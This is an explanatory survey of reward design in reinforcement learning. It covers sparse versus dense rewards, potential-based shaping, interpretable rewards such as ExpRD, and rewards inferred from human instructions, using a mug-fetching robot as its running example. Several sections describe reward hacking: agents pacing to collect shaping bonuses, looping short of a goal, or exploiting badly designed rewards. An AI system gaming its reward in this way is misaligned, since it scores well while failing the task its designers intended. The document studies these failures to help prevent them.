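# Learning Interpretable Rewards from Human Instruction in Place of Sparse Environment Rewards

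## Sparse rewards and the idea of replacing them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal, the reward. The agent receives a reward after it acts, and a learning algorithm makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely, without anyone showing the agent which actions are right. Someone therefore has to choose rewards that represent the task, and for many tasks the obvious choice is 1 for success and 0 for everything else. This sparse reward is easy to specify, but agents learn slowly from it. Researchers have tried to replace it with more informative rewards, which they first wrote by hand and later learned from people's demonstrations, judgements and instructions.

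### The vocabulary, with a mug

A household robot works in two rooms. A person in the living room tells it, "Bring me the mug, and keep off the rug." The mug is in the kitchen, and the rug is just inside the living-room door, on the shortest route between the rooms. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, gives a reward of 1 when the robot hands over the mug and 0 at every other moment. The person is the instructor, someone who specifies the task in words or by feedback and whose intention the reward should express.

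The standard terms, each with its notation:

- A state $s$ describes the situation at one moment: where the robot stands, where the mug is, whether the gripper holds it.
- An action $a$ is one thing the agent can do. This robot has six: four directions to move in, grasp, and release.
- A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. It is the thing the agent learns.
- A reward $r_t = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the number that the agent receives for step $t$.
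- The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards: each step of delay multiplies a reward's worth by $\gamma$.
- The return $G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$ adds up the discounted rewards of one attempt.
- The value function $V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G \mid s_0 = s]$ is the average return from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$.

An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in that episode. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

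Suppose the route across the rug takes ten actions and the route around it takes fourteen, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The first route returns $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$ and the second $0.9^{13} \approx 0.25$. With this kind of reward, a higher value means fewer steps to the goal, as *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* (2024) points out, so the optimal policy walks over the rug. The environment reward, the number the task returns before anyone adds guidance, covers the instruction to reach the goal but not the instruction to avoid the rug.

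The reward is also sparse, meaning that it is zero at almost every step and non-zero only at rare events such as finishing the task. A dense reward distinguishes better steps from worse ones throughout the task.

### Why a sparse reward stalls learning

An untrained agent acts more or less at random. If exactly one sequence of ten actions delivers the mug, and each episode ends after ten actions, the chance of success in an episode is $(1/6)^{10}$, or about one in 60 million. At one attempt per second, the robot would wait about 700 days, on average, for its first reward. Each additional required action multiplies the wait by six.

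That calculation depends heavily on the time limit. Without one, a robot that starts against one wall of a corridor and steps left or right at random takes $n(n+1)$ steps on average to reach a point $n$ steps away, which is only 110 steps when $n = 10$. Random search works well enough when mistakes are easy to undo, but it fails when the path to the reward is long and specific, which *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats as the hard-exploration problem. The usual method of choosing the action that looks best, and occasionally a random one, does not help much there because no action looks better than the others before the first reward.

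Sparse rewards cause the same problem inside the learning algorithm. Many methods adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ by following the gradient of the expected return, the direction in which a small change would raise it. If no episode in a batch earns any reward, the estimated gradient carries no information. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistically Complete Exploration* (2020) describes learning in this case as a random walk through parameter space. A random walk in three or more dimensions is not guaranteed to reach a given region, and the parameter space of a neural-network policy has at least thousands of dimensions.

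Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, distinguish spatial sparsity, where few outcomes earn a reward, from temporal sparsity, where the reward comes only after many steps. Their agent chooses $M$ velocities in a $D$-dimensional space and earns a reward shaped like a narrow bell curve around a target, minus a penalty for effort. By solving the learning equations, they found that if the agent's average endpoint starts $d$ target-widths from the target, training time grows roughly as $e^{d^2/2}/d^2$ for fairly large $d$. Starting five widths away instead of four multiplies the time by more than fifty. Training time also grows exponentially with $D$ under typical starting conditions, but it does not grow with $M$. A longer episode only adds a later phase in which the agent, already hitting the target, straightens its path.

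The last result needs care because the velocities in this model add up, so their order is irrelevant and a later step can correct an earlier mistake. Order does matter in the mug task, where releasing before grasping achieves nothing. The model is therefore better evidence that small targets slow learning than that long tasks don't. It also has an exception, since learning slows only polynomially when the features describing the target vary widely between episodes. But the mathematics does explain the appeal of dense rewards. The agent converges fast within about one width of the target, because every small improvement there changes its reward. A dense reward is meant to create that condition everywhere.

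### Writing the dense reward by hand

The older remedy is reward shaping, which adds an extra reward to the environment reward so that the agent learns faster. In the mug example, a designer might add 0.1 for every step that brings the robot nearer to its next destination and subtract 0.5 for every step on the rug, so that the robot gets feedback from its first move.

Now let the robot step towards the mug, step back, and step forward again. It collects 0.1 on every second step without delivering anything. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and no time limit, pacing like this for ever returns about 5.0, while fetching the mug by the clean route returns less than 2.3. At $\gamma = 0.9$ pacing returns only about 0.5 and delivery wins, so the flaw comes and goes with a setting that has nothing to do with mugs or rugs. (Potential-based shaping, which takes back on a backward step roughly what it paid for the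 forward one, closes this particular loophole.)

Reward hacking is scoring highly on the reward by behaviour that its designer did not want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal test for when it is possible. Take the true reward and a stand-in, and let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be a policy's expected return under each. The pair is hackable if there are two policies with

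$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

so that moving to the policy the stand-in favours makes things worse in truth. In their example a person wants three rooms cleaned and values each at 1. A stand-in that pays only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A stand-in that pays for the attic and the bedroom is safe, at least for a robot that simply cleans or skips each room. Allow every randomised policy and the safety disappears: the only unhackable pairs left are those in which both rewards rank all policies identically or one of them ranks nothing at all. This is a strict standard, since it counts any bad pair of policies whether or not training would ever find it. By the same test the mug robot's environment reward is already hackable, with the rug route as the proof.

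Experts do not reliably avoid such mistakes. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had arrived at their latest reward by trial and error. They then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, design a reward for an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many steps as possible not hungry, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. The reward consisted of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Participants also chose a learning algorithm and its settings.

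Of the 30 participants, 53% submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. Much of the failure depended on the layout, with 83% of the rewards correct when food and water were in adjacent corners but only 47% when they were as far apart as possible. Nearly all participants (97%) added guidance to the reward, although the available algorithms could learn this task from the sparse score alone. One participant reasoned that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty (a reward of 1), worst to be both (−1), and better to be only hungry (0.3) than only thirsty (−0.35). The optimal policy under this reward is to drink water for ever, because staying at the water keeps earning 0.3 while a trip to the food risks a run of −1s on the way back, even though each value looks sensible on its own. Most participants rated situations one at a time in this way, whereas the agent maximises the sum of rewards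 over time.

An hour of testing in a toy grid is limited evidence, but published work has similar problems. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers on driving and judged that 13 clearly used shaping. One reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. They add that shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach, and a designer who watches only the learning curve will miss the lower limit on performance. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, attribute part of the problem to people writing a reward with certain training situations in mind, when the agent later meets others. They propose treating the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations it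 was written for.

The laborious part is the loop of proposing a reward, training a policy, watching it and revising, which some researchers call "graduate student descent", according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026). Language models now run much of that loop, but the quality of the measure used to judge the results remains a problem. On the simulated humanoid walking and crawling tasks in HumanoidBench, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's own reward, and two raters judged all nine unnatural. A scripted policy that hopped along facing backwards scored about as well. There were only two raters, and both co-wrote the paper, but hopping backwards is clearly unnatural.

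### Learning the reward from people

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell (2000) set out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, infers a reward from demonstrations. Given an expert's policy $\pi_E$, it looks for a reward $R$ that makes this policy optimal, so that $J_R(\pi_E) \ge J_R(\pi)$ for every other policy $\pi$. This suits tasks that people can do but cannot easily put into numbers. However, many rewards meet this condition, including a useless one that is the same everywhere. If the instructor walks round the rug with the mug, the detour might mean that rugs are bad, or that the instructor likes to keep close to the wall. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning the most popular version. It prefers the most random behaviour among those that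 match the demonstrations on measured features, and so assumes no more about the expert than the data require.

Preference comparison asks for less. The instructor watches two trajectories, $A$ and $B$, and says which is better. A reward model, meaning a learned function that gives a reward for a state, a step or a whole attempt, assigns them totals $R(A)$ and $R(B)$, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the totals into a predicted choice:

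$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}.$$

Training adjusts the model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. If the clean delivery has a total of 2 and the delivery across the rug a total of 1, the formula predicts that the instructor picks the clean one 73% of the time; a gap of 3 would raise this to 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 5 to both totals doesn't change the prediction. Comparisons take the instructor little effort and work even for tasks they could not perform themselves. But each one provides very little information, because it records only which of two trajectories the instructor chose, not why.

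An instruction can state the reason outright. "Keep off the rug" tells the robot what to avoid before it moves. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two uses of instructions as a source of reward. In the first, the agent has no environment reward on the new task and relies entirely on the reward derived from the instruction. In the second, the environment reward is sparse, and the instruction supplies an extra reward to speed up learning. The mug task has elements of both, because the environment rewards the delivery, though rarely, and provides no reward or penalty for how the robot treats the rug. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys a large literature in which language sets an agent's goals and rewards, and locates many failures in the step from words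 to something the agent can act on. A longer instruction does not by itself make that step more accurate.

A reward built from an instruction must therefore meet two requirements. It must teach the intended task, so that the trained robot brings the mug and stays off the rug, in these two rooms and in others. The instructor must also be able to tell this by looking at the reward, which is why we want it to be interpretable, roughly meaning that a person can read it and trace it to its causes. Meeting one requirement does not guarantee meeting the other. For example, the reward that taught an agent to drink forever consisted of four numbers, so it was easy to read but still taught the wrong behavior.

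## When a dense reward keeps the task the same

The mug robot could profit from pacing because its designer paid for progress and charged nothing for going back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that never changes which behaviour is best. The designer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds to each step from $s$ to $s'$ the reward

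$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent trains on $R' = R + F$, where $R$ is the environment reward. By the theorem, $R'$ and $R$ have exactly the same optimal policies for any potential. A designer will usually give high potentials to promising states, such as those near the mug, but random potentials would also leave the optimal policies unchanged.

### Why the extra reward cancels

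Take any trajectory $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ and add up its discounted extra rewards. For two steps the sum is $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0) + \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and the two terms in $\Phi(s_1)$ cancel. The same happens at every intermediate state of a longer trajectory, so the sum telescopes:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

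If the task goes on for ever and the potentials are bounded, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero. If the task ends, the designer has to set the potential to zero in every terminal state, meaning every state that ends an episode. Either way the shaped return of a trajectory is its original return minus $\Phi(s_0)$. Averaging over trajectories gives, for every policy $\pi$,

$$V'^{\pi}(s) = V^{\pi}(s) - \Phi(s).$$

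Shaping therefore lowers the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The gaps between policies also stay the same, so a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is nearly optimal for the real task, as Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the original paper.

The condition on terminal states is easy to overlook. Suppose the mug robot can also end the episode by stepping out of the front door, and the designer has given the doorway a potential of 1. Leaving immediately then earns an extra 0.9, while the best delivery earns only 0.39. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which takes its potentials from a trained model, gives the terminal-state condition as the only requirement on the potential when episodes are finite.

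Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive constant, may make a bad policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

### A corridor of four steps

A robot stands at the left end of a corridor, four steps from the goal. It earns 1 for the step that reaches the goal and 0 for every other step. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, walking straight to the goal gives a return of $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. Let the potential of each cell be its optimal value, which is the best return available from that cell and is 0 at the goal.

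| Steps to the goal | Potential | Shaped reward, right step | Shaped reward, left step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.729 | 0 | −0.073 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.154 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.171 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.190 |

From the cell three steps away, for example, a step to the right earns $0.9 \times 0.9 - 0.81 = 0$ and a step to the left earns $0.9 \times 0.729 - 0.81 \approx -0.154$. (In the leftmost cell, a step to the left runs into the wall and the robot stays put.) The last step to the right earns 1 from the environment and loses a potential of 1, so its total is also 0. In every cell the correct step has the higher immediate reward, so the robot no longer has to look ahead.

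Now drop the potential and pay a plain bonus of 0.5 for each step towards the goal, with no charge for stepping back. Walking straight to the goal returns $0.5 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) + 0.729 \approx 2.45$. Walking three steps and then pacing for ever between the last two cells returns

$$0.5 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) + \frac{0.5 \times 0.9^4}{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 3.08,$$

so the best policy stops just short of the goal and never enters it. A bonus below about 0.27 would have been harmless here. With $\gamma = 0.99$, however, the limit falls to about 0.02, and a designer would have to know the corridor quite well to get this right.

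A potential can reward progress without this risk. Let it be minus half the distance to the goal, which makes it −2 at the start. The first right step then earns 0.65 and the step back loses 0.30, so pacing still gains reward, which adds up to 2 over an endless episode. But all other behaviour also earns 2 in total, even walking into the wall for ever, so finishing stays ahead by the 0.73 it earns from the environment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) corrects a common misstatement by explaining that a loop can earn shaping reward, but no more than other behaviour does.

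In experiments, agents trained with the plain bonus have gone in circles instead of completing the task. In a 1998 experiment that Klassen quotes, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, deliberately repeated the mistake in two small grids, where an agent that sees only nearby cells has to find the one opening in a wall or in a line of lava. They rewarded the agent whenever its straight-line distance to the goal fell. None of the 20 agents learned the task, and nearly all their test episodes ended in loops. When the same distance was used as a potential, all ten agents learned the wall task and seven of ten learned the lava task.

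### Learning speed depends on the potential

The theorem concerns which policies are best once learning is over. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow, for instance by drawing exploration away from the useful part of the environment.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains why the choice of potential matters so much. Many agents keep a table of estimates of the return each action will bring. Wiewiora proved that an agent with potential-based rewards whose estimates start at zero makes the same updates as an agent without those rewards whose estimates start at $\Phi(s)$. The potential is in effect a first guess at the return. The equivalence is exact for such tables, but Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming it for neural networks.

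In the lava task, whether shaping helped depended on the quality of the guess. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two potentials, one based on straight-line distance and the other on the length of the shortest path around the lava. The average success rate over the whole of training was 0.84 with the path potential, 0.45 with the straight-line potential and 0.56 with no shaping. Most unshaped agents that ran out of time had never found the opening, which the shortest path goes through.

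Shaping also had a drawback that the theorem does not rule out. Since terminal states must have potential zero and all other potentials were negative, the agent received a bonus for falling into the lava. Halfway along the route, that bonus was about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, compared with 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Over a whole episode the bonuses even out, so dying is never the best policy. But early failures would matter on a physical robot, and early in training 53% of episodes ended in the lava with the straight-line potential, compared with 23% without shaping.

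One result remains unexplained. When the agent could see less of the wall task, three of ten runs with the path potential never learned, although every run without shaping did learn. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small reward this potential gives for standing still. They changed that reward to a small penalty, but two of ten runs still failed.

Practical training also departs from the theorem's assumptions. *TACO* (2026), which trains language-model agents to use tools, uses a step reward in the form of a potential difference but then rescales the rewards within groups of attempts. It therefore treats the theorem as an argument that the reward is sound, not as a guarantee.

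### Supplementing, replacing and changing the task

People use the word "shaping" loosely, for new rewards that affect the old one in different ways. A designer can add a new reward to the environment reward, so that the agent still receives both. Ng, Harada and Russell considered this case, and their guarantee holds if the added reward is potential-based.

A designer may also replace the environment reward with an equivalent one, meaning a different function with the same optimal policies. For example, the robot could train on the eight numbers in the corridor table alone. They define the same task, although none of them is positive and nothing marks the goal. Multiplying the environment reward by a positive constant and adding a potential-based term always gives an equivalent reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises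 all the changes that preserve the optimal policies.

If the designer instead writes a reward that defines a new task, the theorem does not apply. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes this distinction for rewards written by language models, which need not have the potential form. Even a bonus that the agent can collect only once may change which trajectory scores best, and a bonus on every step can reward the agent for delaying the finish. Bahrpeyma likewise limits the guarantee to rewards added to the original, unless someone shows explicitly how a replacement relates to it.

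The instruction to keep off the rug changes the task. Under the environment reward, the route across the rug earns about 0.13 more return, and potential-based shaping preserves that advantage whatever the potential. Giving the rug a low potential achieves nothing in the end, because the robot loses reward when it steps on and regains it, adjusted for discounting, when it steps off. A penalty that the robot never regains does make it avoid the rug, provided the penalty reduces the return by more than 0.13 after discounting. The theorem is therefore useful when the environment reward already describes the task correctly, but a hindrance when the instructor wants something that reward leaves out.

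### Informative rewards on a few states

Using the optimal value as potential makes the task trivial to learn, but it assigns a number to almost every state and action. In *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues (2021) wanted a reward that agents can learn from easily and people can read. Their method, ExpRD, assumes a teacher who has already solved the task. The teacher makes the reward as informative as possible while rewarding only a limited number of states, a limit that serves as a proxy for interpretability.

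Informativeness here depends on how far ahead a learner must look before good actions stand out from bad ones. Let $Q_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, counting that step and the next $h$ steps under policy $\pi$. The gap

$$\delta_h(s,a) = Q_h^{\pi}(s,\pi(s)) - Q_h^{\pi}(s,a)$$

is how much worse $a$ looks, over that horizon, than the action $\pi$ would choose. At $h = 0$ only the immediate reward counts. Write $\delta^*(s,a)$ for the true gap, which uses the environment reward and an unlimited horizon. For a chosen optimal policy and a set $H$ of horizons, the experiments score a reward by its total shortfall:

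$$I(R) = -\sum_{h \in H}\;\sum_{s}\;\sum_{a \text{ not optimal}} \max\big(0,\; \delta^*(s,a) - \delta_h(s,a)\big).$$

The highest possible score is 0, and shaping with the optimal value reaches it at every horizon. In the corridor, the environment reward alone distinguishes right from left at $h = 0$ only in the last cell. In the other three cells, the gap between them is 0 instead of 0.073, 0.154 and 0.171, so the score is about −0.40. At $h = 3$, the horizon includes the reward from every cell, so the score is 0.

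ExpRD then solves

$$\max_{Z,\,R}\; I(R) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |Z| \le B, \quad R(s,a) = 0 \text{ outside } Z \cup G, \quad |R(s,a)| \le R_{\max},$$

$$Q_R^{\pi}(s,\pi(s)) \ge Q_R^{\pi}(s,a) + \delta^*(s) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and non-optimal action } a.$$

Here $G$ is the set of goal states, $Z$ the set of other states that may carry a reward, and $B$ the budget. The number $\delta^*(s)$ is the smallest true gap among the bad actions in $s$. The last constraint ensures that any policy optimal under the new reward is also optimal under the original. A teacher who considers some states more important can add a term that favours them. Once $Z$ is fixed, standard solvers can find the best reward. To choose $Z$, ExpRD adds one state at a time, always the one that improves the objective most.

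When the budget is one cell in the corridor and $h = 0$ is the only horizon, the best choice is the cell two steps from the goal. A penalty of 0.171 for going left there raises the score from −0.40 to −0.23.

This guarantee is weaker than that of potential-based shaping, which preserves the ranking of all policies and the distances between them, while ExpRD preserves only the top of the ranking. An agent that stops learning early may therefore prefer the worse of two imperfect policies, and the reward can still be hackable by the strict test of Skalse and colleagues.

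Devidze and colleagues tested ExpRD on two navigation tasks. One is a grid of 49 cells divided into four rooms, where the environment rewards a single action in the goal cell. For comparison, they designed a reward by hand that gave 1 for correct actions and −1 for wrong ones in five important cells, chosen mainly because they were at doorways. Agents trained on this reward settled on inferior behaviour. When ExpRD set the values for the same five cells, the agents learned the task properly. ExpRD did about as well with three cells it had selected itself.

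In the other task, the agent moves along a line and must pick up a key before it goes to the goal. There are infinitely many positions, so the teacher first groups them into 20 intervals, each with and without the key. Agents learned nothing from the environment reward, but they learned well from the ExpRD reward with a budget of five grouped states. The ExpRD reward included a high reward for picking up the key.

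These tasks are tiny, and the method requires solving the task beforehand, so it can't be used when the goal is to find the solution. It makes more sense when the learner is a person, as in an educational game, one of the uses Devidze and colleagues propose.

### Rewards that adapt to the learner

ExpRD writes its reward once, for every learner. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the most useful reward depends on what the learner currently does wrong. In their method, ExpAdaRD, the teacher looks at the learner's policy $\pi_L$, chooses a reward, lets the learner train on it for a while, and repeats. The measure of informativeness comes from asking how much a single learning step on the new reward would improve the policy. In its simplest form it is the average, over the states and actions the learner visits,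 of

$$\mu_T(s)\,\pi_L(a \mid s)\,\big[A_T(s,a) - \bar{A}_T(s)\big]\,\big[R(s,a) - \bar{R}(s)\big].$$

The weight $\mu_T(s)$ is how often a good target policy visits the state. The advantage $A_T(s,a)$ is how much better or worse the action is than following the target policy, and the bars denote averages over the learner's choices in that state. The measure is high when actions with above-average advantage also have above-average reward, especially in states the target policy visits often.

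ExpAdaRD also treats a reward as readable if it has a simple structure, which the teacher fixes in advance, rather than if it has few rewarded states. In the four-room task, an action earns the same reward in every cell of a block, so ten blocks and four actions require 40 numbers. In the key task, the reward follows a small tree that branches on conditions such as whether the agent has the key.

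Agents learned faster with ExpAdaRD than with ExpRD in both tasks, and the advantage grew when the learners started out making different mistakes, such as wrong turns at doorways. For a simplified learner that considers only immediate rewards, the number of rounds needed grows at most in proportion to the number of actions. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla acknowledge that a changing reward might make learning unstable. It is also more work to interpret, because their plots show five successive versions of the reward for each of three learners, and a reader has to go through the whole series to see what a learner was taught.

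In the thesis *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) brings both methods together and rates the main families of rewards on three properties. One is invariance, which means that optimal policies under the new reward are also optimal under the original one.

| Kind of reward | Invariant | Interpretable | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary (success or nothing) | yes | yes | no |
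| Hand-made, for example subgoals | no | yes | yes |
| Potential-based | yes | no | yes |
| Earlier optimisation methods | yes | yes | no |
| Learned by the agent itself | no | not applicable | yes |
| Structured, for example by logic | no | yes | no |

The ratings are one researcher's judgement on a coarse yes-or-no scale. Any potential-based reward counts as informative here, although agents learned the lava task no better with the straight-line potential than with no shaping. The thesis also describes ExploRS, a method without a teacher in which the agent learns its own rewards and adds bonuses for rarely visited states. Neither kind of reward is designed for people to read. In a simplified analysis of a chain with the goal 20 steps to one side and 40 cells on the other, a learner needs at least 524,288 steps on average with neither kind of reward and at most 62 with both.

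### Counting rewarded states as a measure of readability

The number of reward entries matters when someone has to check them one by one for a typing error or a number planted by an attacker. A sparse reward is easier to check this way. In the four-room task, five rewarded cells and the goal hold at most 24 numbers, while a reward on every cell could hold 196.

A dense reward can still be easy to understand. The potential "minus half the distance to the goal" gives a different value to every cell of a building, but the rule is simple. Similarly, subtracting 0.01 from every reward in a task that never ends increases the number of rewarded states from one to all of them, but describing the new reward takes only one more sentence. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the subtraction lowers every return by 0.1, so the task is unchanged. Since equivalent rewards can differ so much in how many states they reward,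 it may be worth simplifying a reward into an equivalent one before displaying it.

A low count can also hide the reason for a reward. The best one-cell answer for the corridor is a penalty of 0.171 for stepping left, applied only two steps from the goal. That cell merely had the largest shortfall when the teacher could make only one correction, but a reader would probably conclude that there is something else special about it. The full table, which penalizes every left step, gives a better idea of what the robot should do.

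Devidze and colleagues judged the readability of the ExpRD rewards from coloured maps of the two tasks, and the map for the key task is quite convincing. The large reward for picking up the key is easy to understand because people would describe the task that way. But the optimisation problem does not favour events that people have words for. It counts states, and one of the useful places for a reward in this task happened to be where the key was.

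## What an instruction says about the reward

Where ExpRD happened on an event that people have words for, a method that learns from instructions starts with the words and has to find the reward. Most of the methods below write the reward as a weighted sum,

$$R(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + w_2\phi_2(s,a) + \dots$$

Each feature $\phi_i$ measures something about a step, such as whether the robot is on the rug, and the weight $w_i$ is how much the instructor values it. Learning the reward means finding out which features matter and how much.

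### Five kinds of input

| Input | Example | What it implies about the reward | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command naming a goal | "Bring me the mug." | States in which the instructor has the mug are worth reaching | The route, the speed, and what the robot may damage on the way |
| Constraint | "Keep off the rug." | Steps on the rug are bad | How bad they are, and whether the kitchen mat counts as a rug |
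| Description | "I hate stains on that rug." | Stains have a negative weight, today and later | Whether the robot may cross the rug with an empty mug |
| Correction | "No, go round," or a push | The new path is better than the old one | Which difference between the two paths mattered |
| Running evaluation | A rating that rises and falls as the robot moves | The current step is good or bad | Which aspect of the step the instructor is rating |

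The weighted sum represents constraints poorly. If the rug has a negative weight, the robot will still cross it when the gain is large enough, even if the instructor meant "never". When crossing the rug lowers the return by 0.2 and the usual detour lowers it by 0.13, the robot takes the detour. But if someone blocks the usual way and the detour takes forty steps, it lowers the return by 0.37, and the robot crosses the rug.

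Corrections are hard to interpret because one push changes many things at once. Pushing the robot off the rug also moves it nearer the wall and lengthens its path. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which robots learned fewer unintended lessons by updating only the feature that had changed most. The paper itself proposes letting the person move an object while the robot's motion stays fixed, so that only that object can explain the change.

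Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, handle descriptions, verbal corrections and evaluations with a single equation. They measure how positive or negative a remark is, call this number $\zeta$, and assume that

$$\zeta = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + \text{noise},$$

where the numbers $f_i$ mark the features that the remark is about. Suppose the robot delivers the mug after two steps across the rug. "I don't like you on the rug" concerns one feature, so only the rug's weight falls. "You should have gone round" concerns the features of the detour. "Well done" concerns everything the robot just did, so the weight of the rug rises along with the weight of the delivery.

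In an experiment on which kinds of instruction people use, 104 pairs played a game in which a learner steered a robot to collect coloured shapes. A teacher, who knew what the shapes were worth, sent the learner chat messages after each round. Evaluations appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptions in 34%, and corrections that named a better action in only 6%. Teachers mostly described the valuable shapes at first and switched to praise as the learner improved. Naming the best set of shapes would have taken many words, so the low share of corrections may be specific to this game.

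### The literal reading

The simplest way to get a reward from an instruction is to reward the agent when the condition described in the instruction holds. For "Bring me the mug", this is the sparse environment reward. In *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015) trained a model to match commands with reward functions, using demonstrations of people's commands. Earlier systems had translated each command into a sequence of robot actions, which often fails in a new situation. A reward function leaves the choice of actions to the robot, so the model also worked in new environments and on a robot with different actions.

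Under this reading, the command still leaves the robot to find the mug by luck, and the constraint creates a worse problem. If the robot earns 1 for each step when "off the rug" is true, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ it can get a discounted return of 10 by staying in the kitchen for ever, but only about 8 by delivering the mug by the clean route, which ends the episode. The reward should instead penalise steps when the condition is false, so whoever translates the instruction has to recognise that it is a constraint.

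A literal reading also ignores why the instructor spoke. If the instructor says "Go round" to keep a robot off a rug, a robot that takes the instruction literally will keep making the detour after the rug is gone.

### The pragmatic reading

On the pragmatic reading, the listener asks which reward would have led the speaker to choose these words. Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation. For an utterance $u$ and a candidate reward with weights $w$,

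$$P(w \mid u) = \frac{P(u \mid w)\,P(w)}{\sum_{w'} P(u \mid w')\,P(w')}.$$

The prior $P(w)$ is how likely the reward seemed before the instructor spoke, and $P(u \mid w)$ is how likely a speaker with that reward would be to say $u$. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, split the second term in two:

$$P(u \mid w) = \alpha\,P_{\text{action}}(u \mid w) + (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid w).$$

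The first part covers speakers who only want the right action now, and the second covers speakers who want to describe what they like. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of each part.

In the earlier example, the instructor's detour round the rug with the mug was ambiguous. It could reflect reward A, which penalises steps on the rug, or reward B, which favours staying close to the wall. The probabilities below are invented values of $P_{\text{reward}}$.

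| Utterance | Under reward A | Under reward B |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep off the rug." | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| "Stay close to the wall." | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| "Go round." | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Both rewards favour the same route today. If all three sentences identify that route equally well, $P_{\text{action}}$ is 1/3 everywhere. Now the instructor says "Keep off the rug." With $\alpha = 0.5$, the utterance has probability $0.5 \times 0.333 + 0.5 \times 0.60 \approx 0.467$ under A and $0.5 \times 0.333 + 0.5 \times 0.05 \approx 0.192$ under B. Starting from equal priors, the probability of A becomes

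$$\frac{0.467}{0.467 + 0.192} \approx 0.71.$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the probability of A would be 0.92. With $\alpha = 1$, it would stay at 0.5, because the words would then only indicate the route. "Go round" leaves it at 0.5 for any $\alpha$. The result also depends on the prior. If A had started at 0.2, the original instruction and $\alpha$ would have raised it only to 0.38. The difference between A and B shows up when someone moves the rug against the wall.

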